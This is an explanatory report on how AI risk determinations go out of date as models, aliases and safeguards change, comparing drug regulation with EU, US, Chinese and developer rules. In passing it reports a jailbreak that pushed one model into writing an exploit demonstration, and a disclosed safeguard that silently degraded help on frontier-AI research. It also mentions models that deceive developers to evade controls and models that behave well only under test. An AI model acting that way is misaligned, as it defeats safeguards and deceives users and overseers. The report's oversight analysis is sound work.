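# Keeping AI risk determinations current when models update faster than regulators review

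## How a risk determination goes out of date

deepseek-chat is the name under which DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, offered its general chat model to other companies' software from May 2024. A program that wanted an answer sent its request, with that name attached, to DeepSeek's application programming interface (API), the channel through which one company's software calls on another's. The name stayed the same and the model behind it did not. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, count ten documented releases under it in nineteen months.

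DeepSeek's *Change Log* lists ten versions released under one model name between 17 May 2024 and 1 December 2025, an average of one about every nine weeks. The intervals were very uneven. The version of 22 September 2025 lasted a week, and the one of 24 March 2025 lasted five months. Some of the changes were large. With the March 2025 release, the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 39.6 to 59.4 per cent. In June 2024 DeepSeek reported that the model had become much better at playing whatever character a user asked for. That is a selling point, but also a new thing to test for anyone worried about what a chatbot will do in character. The ten entries report scores for coding, mathematics and following instructions, but no safety tests. In April 2026 DeepSeek switched the name to another model and announced that it would retire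 the name in July.

If a school had tested deepseek-chat in the summer of 2024 and found it safe enough for homework help, by the end of 2025 that name would have referred to a different model from the one the school had judged. Such a judgement is a risk determination, which is a recorded decision by a regulator, an auditor or a developer that a particular product's risk is or is not acceptable, with the evidence for it. Drug regulators have issued them for generations. AI developers now publish safety tests of their own models, and Abraham and Bucknall note that regulators, researchers and businesses that build on the models increasingly use those tests as evidence.

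A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, whose weights (the numbers that are set in training and govern the model's output) do not change. An alias is a stable name that the provider can point to a new snapshot at any time, as DeepSeek did with deepseek-chat. Version drift is the growing difference between the version that someone assessed and the version in use. A silent update is a change that affects behaviour and that the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and date. The ten releases were not silent, since DeepSeek announced each one, but the school's judgement would still have gone out of date unless somebody there read the change log and acted on it.

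### Five parts, each with its own way of ageing

A usable determination specifies a product and a use, cites evidence, applies a threshold and includes a date. Any of these can become outdated while the others stay current. The first two months of one product in 2026 show most of the ways this happens.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released two products built on the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. A finding that Fable 5 was safe for the public would not show that Mythos 5 was safe, even though the two had the same weights. A risk determination has to name the product and its use, because the risk does not depend on the model alone.

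Three days later the evidence changed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards, so that it identified software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. The US government learned of the finding and applied export controls, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using both models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone. People had learned more about Fable 5 in those three days, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the model itself had changed.

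Their evidence was also open to argument. Anthropic gave the same task to other models and found that every one it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. This would mean that the Amazon report revealed very little extra danger. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it still trained a new safeguard against the technique before the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

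Risk thresholds also shift over time. After this episode Anthropic proposed a scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, for the severity of a jailbreak, meaning a technique that gets round a model's safeguards. The scale has four measures: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models; how many kinds of attack it opens up; how much skill an attacker needs to use it; and how easily someone could obtain it. As widely available models improve, the same behaviour from the same product scores lower on the first measure, so a determination that once ruled it out becomes too strict. Scores on the last measure can rise, because a secret technique becomes easier to obtain once somebody posts it online. An old determination may therefore overstate or understate a risk.

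A model's uses can widen even if the model doesn't change. On 13 November 2026 DeepSeek let developers connect deepseek-flash, its current small model, to web search, uploaded files and web pages. It also added a safety check that reviews the model's inputs and outputs, and told developers who serve the public to switch it on. Two companies can now build on the same model, one with search but no safety check and the other with the check but no search, so an assessment of one product would be of little use in judging the other.

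A determination can also go out of date because the tests behind it were flawed from the start. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that tests of a model's behaviour can mislead because the test questions had leaked into its training data, or because training taught the model to behave well under test and not elsewhere. When a better method exposes the error, the old result no longer holds, even if the product and its use have not changed. This is the main reason to date a determination, since a later reader can then work out which methods the assessor could have used.

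### Three layers at which a system changes

People who use an AI product are using a deployed system, which includes the model and its instructions, safety filters, tools, routing and settings. Abraham and Bucknall, who also scored sixteen providers on how openly they document their changes, sort those changes into three layers.

Model-layer changes alter the weights. A provider may train the model further, train a smaller model to imitate it, or store the weights at lower numerical precision to save computing power. On 31 July 2026, DeepSeek replaced the model behind the name deepseek-v4-flash, and customers received the new version without having to do anything. The new model had the same architecture and size as the old one and differed only in its post-training, the late stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. DeepSeek reported that it far outperformed the preview of V4-Pro,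 the other model in the family, on tests of multi-step computer work.

System-layer changes alter what surrounds the weights. Fable 5 came back on 1 July 2026 under its old name with a new classifier, a small AI system that monitors each exchange and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic reported that the classifier stopped the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Five weeks later, Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards. Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85 per cent. Someone assessing Fable 5 in June would have found that it mostly gave no medical advice, but by mid-August it would interpret a user's lab results.

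Safeguards at this layer may also work without users knowing. Fable 5's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, disclosed that the system would make itself less effective on requests about building frontier AI models without telling the user. Willison noted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) that Anthropic promised to make this safeguard visible after an outcry.

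Surface-layer changes make what looks like one product differ depending on where people use it. DeepSeek's 31 July update changed the API but not the phone app or website, so a regulator who tried the app that week would have learnt little about what DeepSeek was selling to software companies. Abraham and Bucknall also count replacing one model with another in mid-conversation as a surface-layer change. This happens routinely with Fable 5. When the biology classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 5, a less capable model in that field, writes the answer instead.

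The layers can be hard to tell apart in practice. On 13 March 2026, eight days after releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI fixed a small bug in the component that turns images into input for the model. It told customers that some uses might improve and that they did not need to do anything. That component could be classed as part of the model or as part of the system around it, but either way, anyone who had tested GPT-5.4 on medical images in its first week would have wanted to know about the fix.

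### How often developers release, and how long a drug review takes

Developers' dated release notes show their release cadence, the rate at which they put new or changed versions into use. In 2026 Anthropic launched Claude models on at least twelve dates. Eight of them, from 5 February to 1 September, appear in Anthropic's *Release notes* for its apps, and four more, from 22 September to 9 November, appear in its *Claude Platform release notes* for software developers. That is an average of one launch every 25 days, counting the Fable and Mythos pairs as single launches.

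This figure mixes large and small models, so following one line of models at a time is fairer. The dates for OpenAI's models come from its *Changelog*, except for GPT-6 Astra. Fox Business reported that model's 3 September unveiling in *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*.

| Developer and line | Versions launched in 2026 | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus | 4.6 (5 February), 4.7 (16 April), 4.8 (28 May), 5 (24 July), 5.5 (22 September) | 57 days |
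| OpenAI, main GPT models | 5.4 (5 March), 5.5 (24 April), 5.6 (9 July), 6 Astra (3 September) | 61 days |
| DeepSeek, Flash models | V4 (24 April), V4-0731 (31 July), V4.1 (10 September), V4.1-1017 (17 October) | 59 days |

Each of the three companies replaced its model about every two months. deepseek-chat had changed at nearly the same speed in the two years before. OpenAI's pace was not new either. It released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, according to 9to5Mac, and six more numbered versions before GPT-6 Astra just under thirteen months later.

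Google's intervals look somewhat longer, though the evidence is thinner. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 18 November 2025 and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 93 days later. On 9 March 2026 it shut down the older model and redirected that model's name to the new one, so a name containing one version number came to refer to a different version. By 23 November, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, customers of its code-security tool could choose Gemini 4 Neon.

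Aliases can change faster than the numbered models. OpenAI's chat-latest alias points to whichever model ChatGPT is using, and OpenAI switched it to a new snapshot on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June and 6 August 2026. OpenAI warns customers that the alias changes and recommends a numbered model for serious use.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug within ten months of accepting it, or about a year after submission. For drugs that promise a significant improvement over existing treatment, the target is six months from acceptance. If Claude Opus 4.6 had been submitted for a standard review on its launch day, the decision would be due in February 2027, but four later Opus models were already on sale by the end of September 2026. Google closed Gemini 3 Pro Preview after 111 days, before even the faster review would have finished.

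The comparison is rough. Launch dates don't measure changes in risk, and some new versions must matter less for safety than others. But the count leaves out most system-layer changes, which release notes cover patchily, so it probably understates how often the product people use has changed. A review also need not take a year. The FDA takes that long because it reads the results of an entire programme of trials.

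### The life of a drug under regulation

Drug regulators use a method that Carpenter and Ezell call "approval regulation." The regulator requires a firm to test its product before selling it, then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may sell it.

A firm develops a molecule and tests it on animals. Before giving the drug to people in the United States, the firm must obtain Investigational New Drug status for it, so the FDA knows about it from then on. Phase I trials look for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase II and III trials test whether the drug works in patients and what harm it does. The regulator follows the results on roughly the same schedule as the firm, though in less detail.

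The firm then submits the trial results and its manufacturing data in a new drug application, which the regulator approves or refuses. An approval covers a particular molecule for a stated use. The label draws on the trials to set out that use, the dose and the known harms, and the regulator reviews its wording before the drug goes on sale. Doctors may still prescribe the drug for other conditions, so uses change after approval in medicine as well.

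After a drug is approved, the regulator can require more trials, known as Phase IV, and it inspects factories. It also carries out pharmacovigilance, the detection, assessment and prevention of harm from medicines already on sale. Analysts search adverse event reports from firms and doctors, along with large databases of patient records, for a signal, a pattern that suggests a new or larger harm and needs investigation. For products in general, including medical devices and AI systems, this work is usually called post-market surveillance. If an investigation confirms the signal, the regulator can have the firm change the label or add a warning, and in the worst case it can take the drug off the market.

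Congress built this system in stages. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the federal government inspect and remove medicines only after they were on sale. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962, both after crises. Firms also have a commercial motive to cooperate. Most of their profit comes from new drugs, so a company that misbehaves over one product will soon face the same regulator with another.

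### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that this arrangement, applied simply, would suit frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. One of their reasons is that nobody can say clearly what the regulated product is. A drug molecule is the same in the laboratory, the trial and the pharmacy. An AI model passes through many hands, and a company can alter its risk by training it further or building it into software that lets it act by itself. It is unclear when such changes create a new product that needs a new approval. It is therefore also unclear when evidence about one system applies to another. Regulators can pool the experience of thousands of patients because all of them took the same substance, whereas a report of harm from one AI system may or may not be relevant to the next.

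Their second reason is that the harms of frontier AI are less well understood than those of drugs. Most of what can go wrong with a drug is known, and specialists can estimate how likely it is, since they have studied harms such as liver damage for decades. With frontier AI the probabilities are often missing, a condition that the economist Frank Knight distinguished from ordinary risk in 1921. Carpenter and Ezell also suspect that nobody has thought of some of the harms yet. Testers tend to look for what they can already imagine. For example, the stress tests regulators ran on American mortgage finance before 2008 did not include a steep enough fall in house prices.

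They also think the risks may spread. A failed drug that is never released hurts nobody, but thieves can copy the weights of an unreleased model, and a laboratory in a less strict country can build something similar. Drug regulation relies heavily on the power to withdraw a product, but withdrawing a model does little about copies. They therefore argue that international agreement on rules would matter far more for AI than for medicines.

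Despite these objections, Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that approval regulation for AI is impossible. They note that the drug system took most of a century to grow, and they expect AI regulators to learn from lighter rules first. Their objection about the product bears most directly on keeping a determination current, because a reviewer cannot tell whether an old finding still applies without knowing whether the product is still the one that was tested.

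A drug's molecule stays fixed after approval. Its maker may change the factory or the tablet coating under separate rules, but ten years of adverse event reports all concern the same substance, so the evidence accumulates. When an AI model is replaced every two months, regulators must either start collecting evidence again for each version or rely on evidence from earlier versions. Relying on earlier evidence assumes that it still applies, and someone ought to check that assumption.

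Some medical products already change after approval. The FDA regulates software that reads scans or helps set insulin doses as a medical device, and this software receives updates like any other. Its maker must return to the agency when a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, the maker can also ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, listing future changes it may then make without a new application. Abraham and Bucknall make a similar point about aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices, which all have formal requirements to disclose changes and re-evaluate products, though they acknowledge that AI's risks are not identical.

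This reply shows that regulators can handle products that change, but it does less to resolve the other difficulties. A program that reads chest scans has one stated use, and its errors are easy to count by comparing its readings with what doctors later find. A general-purpose model has no single use, and there is no agreement on what to count as an error when assessing the gravest harms people fear from it.

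### Four answers

Regulators, researchers and developers have four main ways of keeping a determination current. Continuous monitoring means constantly collecting and analysing evidence from use, and reopening the determination if the evidence justifies it. Periodic relisting makes a product's permission lapse on a fixed date unless somebody redoes or confirms the assessment. Change-triggered review requires a new review whenever the provider makes a change of a defined kind or size. Staged permission, which drug regulators call adaptive licensing, starts with a narrow group of users, then widens, narrows or ends access as planned evidence arrives.

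## What current AI rules require when a model changes

Measure 7.6 of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets the most detailed requirements in current AI regulation for when a model changes. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that signs it can use it to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The safety part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to the most capable models, and the experts who led its drafting assumed it would cover about five to fifteen companies. Signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

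Before a signatory puts such a model on the market, it sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. In the report, the developer justifies its conclusion that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. These are society-wide risks, such as help with biological weapons or people losing control of the model. The Model Report is therefore a risk determination made by the developer, and the Code doesn't require the AI Office to approve it before launch. The developer must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

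### Five grounds for an update

A signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. Measure 7.6 gives five examples:

- One of the conditions that the developer listed in advance has come about.
- The model's capabilities, its propensities (tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive) or its affordances (such as the tools it can use) have changed materially or will do so. Further post-training, extra tools and more computing power at the time of use can all cause this.
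- People are using the model in materially different ways, or companies are building it into different products.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments show that the original assessment was inaccurate, or evaluation methods have materially improved.

This list covers most of the ways a determination goes out of date. A developer has to act on a wider use, a flawed test or a rival's accident even if its own model hasn't changed. System-layer changes can also count, since a new tool changes what the model can do without changing its weights. The list omits shifting thresholds, but the Code covers those elsewhere. Each signatory must reassess its Framework, a document with its criteria for acceptable risk, at least every twelve months.

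The word "materially" is hard to apply, and the developer interprets it first. OpenAI's March 2026 fix to the way GPT-5.4 handles images would probably not count as material for most risks. Anthropic's loosening of the biology safeguards for Fable 5 is harder to classify. It greatly changed what an ordinary user could get from the product, but the company could argue that it left the risk of biological weapons about the same.

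The deadline for an update depends on what prompted it. If a developer learns something new about a model already on sale, it should finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time". If the developer makes a change that calls for an update, it must finish the report and a full risk assessment before the change reaches the market. A full assessment means identifying the risks, analysing each one, deciding whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adding safeguards and starting again. The developer may reuse any part of an earlier assessment that still applies.

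The Code also requires a full assessment before any new model goes on sale, but what counts as new isn't always obvious. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a large pre-training run, and everything the same developer later builds on it, as one model. On that reading, DeepSeek's July 2026 update to its Flash model, which altered only the post-training, would be a change to an existing model. A European company making such an update under the Code would need a new assessment only if it judged that the change undermined the old one.

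### A developer that ships every five weeks

Suppose a signatory releases a more capable model every five weeks, compared with an average of about two months for Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek in 2026. Model 1 comes out in week 0, Model 2 in week 5, and so on.

Each model has capabilities that the last one lacked, so the developer needs a full assessment and a current Model Report before each launch. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for evaluators to test for most risks. That is four weeks, so a developer that releases a model every five weeks must either start testing each model almost as soon as it has released the previous one or run overlapping teams. Being able to reuse earlier work will help a lot, but it also gives a busy developer an incentive to conclude that the earlier work still applies.

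Outside testers face the same time pressure. The developer must bring in independent evaluators unless it searches for qualified ones and finds none. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days, which would take another four weeks.

The AI Office may also receive the full results late. It normally gets the report by launch day, but a developer acting in good faith may delay the full version by up to 15 business days if it sends a shorter interim report at once. In this example, the full report could arrive three weeks after launch, only two weeks before the company releases a newer model.

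Measure 7.6 also has a fixed interval. A developer must send an updated report at least every six months for any model "amongst their respective most capable models available on the market". It has three exemptions:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk that the developer has identified.

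The six-monthly duty never adds to what the five-week developer must do. Model 1 reaches six months in week 26, a week after Model 6 goes on sale. By then it is five models behind and unlikely to count as one of the most capable, though the Code does not specify how many models that phrase covers. Even if the AI Office includes Model 1, the developer is exempt because Model 7 is due four weeks later, in week 30. The same applies to every later model, since each reaches six months a week after one launch and about four weeks before the next. If the AI Office instead treats all the releases as versions of one model, the report that accompanies each launch satisfies the duty.

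This developer files about ten reports a year, though the six-monthly rule alone would require only two. The gap is in the review of its older models. Customers may keep using Model 1 for a year or longer, but after its first report the developer has no deadline to reassess it and must do so only if there is a material change or new evidence.

The exemption for an imminent successor matters less at the pace of releases in 2026. When one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models turned six months old, three successors would already be out and the next would be about six weeks away, too far off for the exemption to apply. Anthropic would have to argue instead that the old model was no longer among its most capable.

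The six-monthly duty clearly applies to a developer whose best model stays its best for more than about seven months and changes in that time. The exemption for unchanged models does not contain the word "materially", so a developer that made twenty small changes, none of which requires an update by itself, would still lose the exemption and have to report. This makes the six-monthly update the Code's main fixed-date check on version drift through small changes, although frequent releases remove older models from its scope.

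### Models that count as "similarly safe or safer"

To use the exemption for similarly safe models, a developer must compare its model with a safe reference model. The reference can be a model that has been through the full process and whose report the AI Office has received, or one that was on sale before the Commission published the chapter in July 2025. The developer must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

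The newer model then has to meet three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way it could cause the harm. It must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on lightweight benchmarks of general ability and abilities relevant to the risk. The developer must also know of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability if they don't materially increase the risk.

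If a model passes for a given risk, the developer no longer has to use independent outside evaluators for that risk or give outside researchers the special access that the Code otherwise requires. If it passes for every risk, the six-monthly updates are no longer required either. The five-week developer's main models would not normally qualify, because their scores keep rising, but its smaller and cheaper ones would. This is sensible up to a point, because a full outside evaluation of a weak model adds little when the same company already sells a strong one that it has assessed.

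One weakness is that the appendix does not make clear whether a model that qualified by comparison can become the reference for the next one. If it can, small gains could add up to a large one without any single comparison failing. Another is that when a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. In that time, a developer that releases a model every five weeks would release five more. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, described the clause as "pretty broad ranging". The speaker also expected the AI Office to enforce the Code in some areas first and in others later.

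### Monitoring and incident deadlines under the Code

Most grounds for an update depend on someone noticing them, so the Code also requires monitoring after release. The developer must gather information about the model's capabilities, how it tends to behave and its effects until it withdraws the model from sale. If the developer runs its own products on the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, it must monitor the model in those products.

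The Code lets the developer choose its methods. The Code's examples include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding faults, searches of public forums and known malware for signs of misuse, and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. However, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. If the evaluators follow certain rules, the developer may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings. It can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

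Developers must also run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points that they choose. They can define these points by time, amount of training, number of people with access or new tools. If the results are worrying, developers widen the assessment or start the full process again.

Serious incidents have fixed deadlines, which run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved:

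| Type of incident | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer then reports every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. These deadlines are much tighter than any deadline for redoing the risk determination. If someone stole a model's weights, the AI Office could learn of the theft within five days, then wait a "reasonable" time to hear whether the developer still considered the model's risks acceptable.

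### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The Code deals with general-purpose models. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, which are AI products for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring, policing or medical diagnosis. Before selling one, its provider must check it against the Act's requirements, a process called a conformity assessment. Providers do most of these assessments themselves, but an outside body must assess some systems, including many medical devices.

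Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The test applies to the whole system, so a new filter or a rewritten system prompt can qualify, just as new weights can.

Under the AI Act, the provider of a system that keeps learning after it goes on sale can describe future changes and their expected effect in the original assessment. Changes that stay within that description do not trigger a new assessment. The FDA's predetermined change control plans work in much the same way, but an FDA reviewer approves those plans, whereas under the AI Act the provider often approves its own.

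The Act also requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime. Certificates issued by an outside body last at most four years for the listed sensitive uses and five years for AI in products that other EU laws already cover, after which the provider needs a reassessment. This is a form of periodic relisting, though at the 2026 release rate about 25 versions of Claude Opus would appear during a four-year certificate.

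These rules are hard to apply when a model is accessed through an alias. Suppose a recruitment company builds a high-risk screening tool on a general-purpose model and accesses the model through an alias. When the model's developer points the alias to a new snapshot, the recruitment company has changed nothing, but it is still the provider of the tool and has to work out whether the tool still complies. It can't do that unless it knows about the switch. Using a fixed snapshot avoids the problem until the developer retires that snapshot.

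In practice, none of this applies to most systems yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start for the main high-risk rules. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### California, New York and Illinois

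In the United States, the states set the binding rules. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so updates can bring a model under the law. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have heavier duties.

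A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. A large developer's report must summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders took part. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological weapon attack, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage.

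The law does not define "substantially modified". It requires each large developer to explain in a published framework how it decides when a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a new report, so each developer sets the threshold for its own reporting. If its framework covers only changes to the weights, weakening a classifier may not require a new report.

The developer's choice of trigger binds it, because the law also requires it to comply with the framework it has published. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties if the developer does not comply or makes a materially false statement about its compliance. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. A precise trigger gives the state something to enforce, so a company may be tempted to choose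 a vague one.

Large developers must review the framework at least once a year. If they make a "material modification" to it, they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law does not define that phrase either (DLA Piper, 2025). A developer could therefore change its own test for a substantial modification and explain the change a month later.

Models that a company uses only internally need no transparency report. For these, the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that it specifies, which can be less frequent. Three months is one of the shortest fixed intervals in any current AI law, but the developer only has to summarise assessments that already exist.

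SB 53's incident rules do little to reopen a risk determination. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The main exception is when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 would not have qualified, because nobody reported any harm from it, though it might have counted as a near miss under the EU Code.

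New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Its trigger is nearly the same as California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that developers must publish a report on new models and substantially modified versions of old ones, but that companies that only use or build on someone else's model are not covered. Legislators kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but dropped outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

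Illinois's governor signed the third state law on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it goes further than the other two by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The Illinois General Assembly used California's phrase "substantially modified enough" in the bill, so the developer's own framework again determines when a model has changed enough to meet that threshold. Morrison Foerster describes the same yearly framework review and 30-day rule for publishing changes as in California in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

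The audit could be the strongest check in any of the three states, because an outsider could see whether a developer had applied its own trigger honestly, but it will be slow. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start of the audit and framework duties, a year after the rest of the law. At the 2026 rate, an auditor who came once a year would find about six new versions of Claude Opus each time. The audit also examines whether the company followed its procedures, which a company can do even when those procedures are weak.

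### The federal order of June 2026

The US federal government has chosen a voluntary scheme. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are strong enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or permit.

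The order has no provision for models that change after release. Its voluntary scheme refers to models "under development" but doesn't specify whether a new snapshot of a model already on sale would qualify. This is a large omission for a scheme about cyberattacks, since extra post-training can greatly improve a model's ability to work on software by itself.

The detailed framework might fill the gap, but few people have seen it. The White House finalised it in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. People briefed on the framework told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly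 define either term. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release, which should make the government's findings more relevant at launch but leaves less time to fix problems.

The 30-day period is also long compared with the time between releases. If Anthropic gave the government the full 30 days for every version of Opus, the government would be examining an unreleased Opus more than half the time. The government can also act outside the voluntary scheme. Ten days after the order, it used export controls to force a change in who could use Fable 5.

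### China's filing rules

Under China's 2023 rules, a company that offers generative AI to the public and could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The rules mainly address what the service tells people, including on politics, so this is a different kind of determination from one about catastrophic risk.

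Several triggers apply after the first filing. Under the 2022 algorithm rules, the company has ten working days to update its entry when the registered information changes. Rules on synthetic content, in force since January 2023, require a security assessment when a company launches a new product, application or function that could shape public opinion. Under a 2018 regulation, a large rise in users can itself require a new assessment if it significantly changes the service's ability to influence the public. The EU and American rules have no such trigger.

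China also addresses model updates directly. In technical requirements from February 2024, its cybersecurity standards committee asked providers to repeat their own security assessment after an important update or upgrade. As in California, the weak point is that the provider judges which updates are important and does the assessment itself.

### What developers promise in their own frameworks

Under SB 53 a large developer must keep to the framework it publishes, so a company's own timetable can carry legal force.

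Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must also publish an explanation of how that model affects the last report's analysis. Earlier versions had a more mechanical trigger, requiring a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power (a measure that also counts improvements in training methods) or after six months' worth of accumulated post-training. Outsiders could have disputed those numbers more easily than they can dispute whether a model is "significantly" more capable.

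The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no fixed interval for reassessment. It covers new models that advance the company's frontier and updates to existing models that bring an unexpectedly large capability gain. It also covers changes in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or releasing its weights, if they make the earlier reports no longer applicable. This includes more system-layer changes than SB 53 requires, but the test for them is circular in practice, because OpenAI has to examine a change before it can know whether its earlier reports still apply.

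Google DeepMind has replaced its numerical testing intervals with general wording. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, the company aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In the February 2025 revision, it promised to test its strongest models "regularly". These policies do not show whether any of the companies has kept to its schedule.

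### The rules compared

| Rule | What triggers a new determination | Fixed interval | Who checks | Do system-layer changes count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Measure 7.6 | Reasonable grounds to think the old justification is materially undermined | Six months for the most capable models, with three exemptions | The developer decides and the AI Office receives the report | Yes, if they materially change capabilities, behaviour, access to tools or use |
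| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | Certificates last four or five years | Usually the provider; an outside body for some products | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | A new or substantially modified model | Yearly framework review; summaries on internal use every three months or on an agreed schedule | The Attorney General can seek penalties; nobody approves the report | Depends on the developer's framework |
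| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A new or substantially modified model | None for the transparency report | The state, without outside audits | Unclear; the duty refers to the model |
| Illinois (from January 2027; audits from 2028) | A new or substantially modified model | Yearly framework review and audit | An independent auditor, once a year | Depends on the developer's framework |
| US order of June 2026 | Planned release of a covered model; voluntary | None | Federal agencies, for up to 30 days | No provision |
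| China, filing and assessment rules | New functions, important updates, changed filing details or a large rise in users | None for the public filing | The internet regulator, with self-assessment by the provider | Yes, for new functions that could shape public opinion |
| Anthropic, policy of February 2026 | A significantly more capable model | Risk Report every three to six months | Mainly Anthropic | Not by themselves, unless they make the model significantly more capable |
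| OpenAI, framework of April 2025 | A new frontier model, an unexpected gain, or a change that makes old reports inapplicable | None | Mainly OpenAI | Yes, if they make the old reports inapplicable |

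## The case for continuous monitoring

Supporters of continuous monitoring treat every approval as provisional, because nobody can learn much about rare harms until the public is using a product. Companies usually test a medicine on fairly few patients for a limited time before it goes on sale. *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* gives this as a reason trials often miss reactions that are rare or slow to appear. Trial patients must also meet strict criteria. The people who later take the drug tend to be older, have several illnesses and take several other prescription drugs, according to *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency*.

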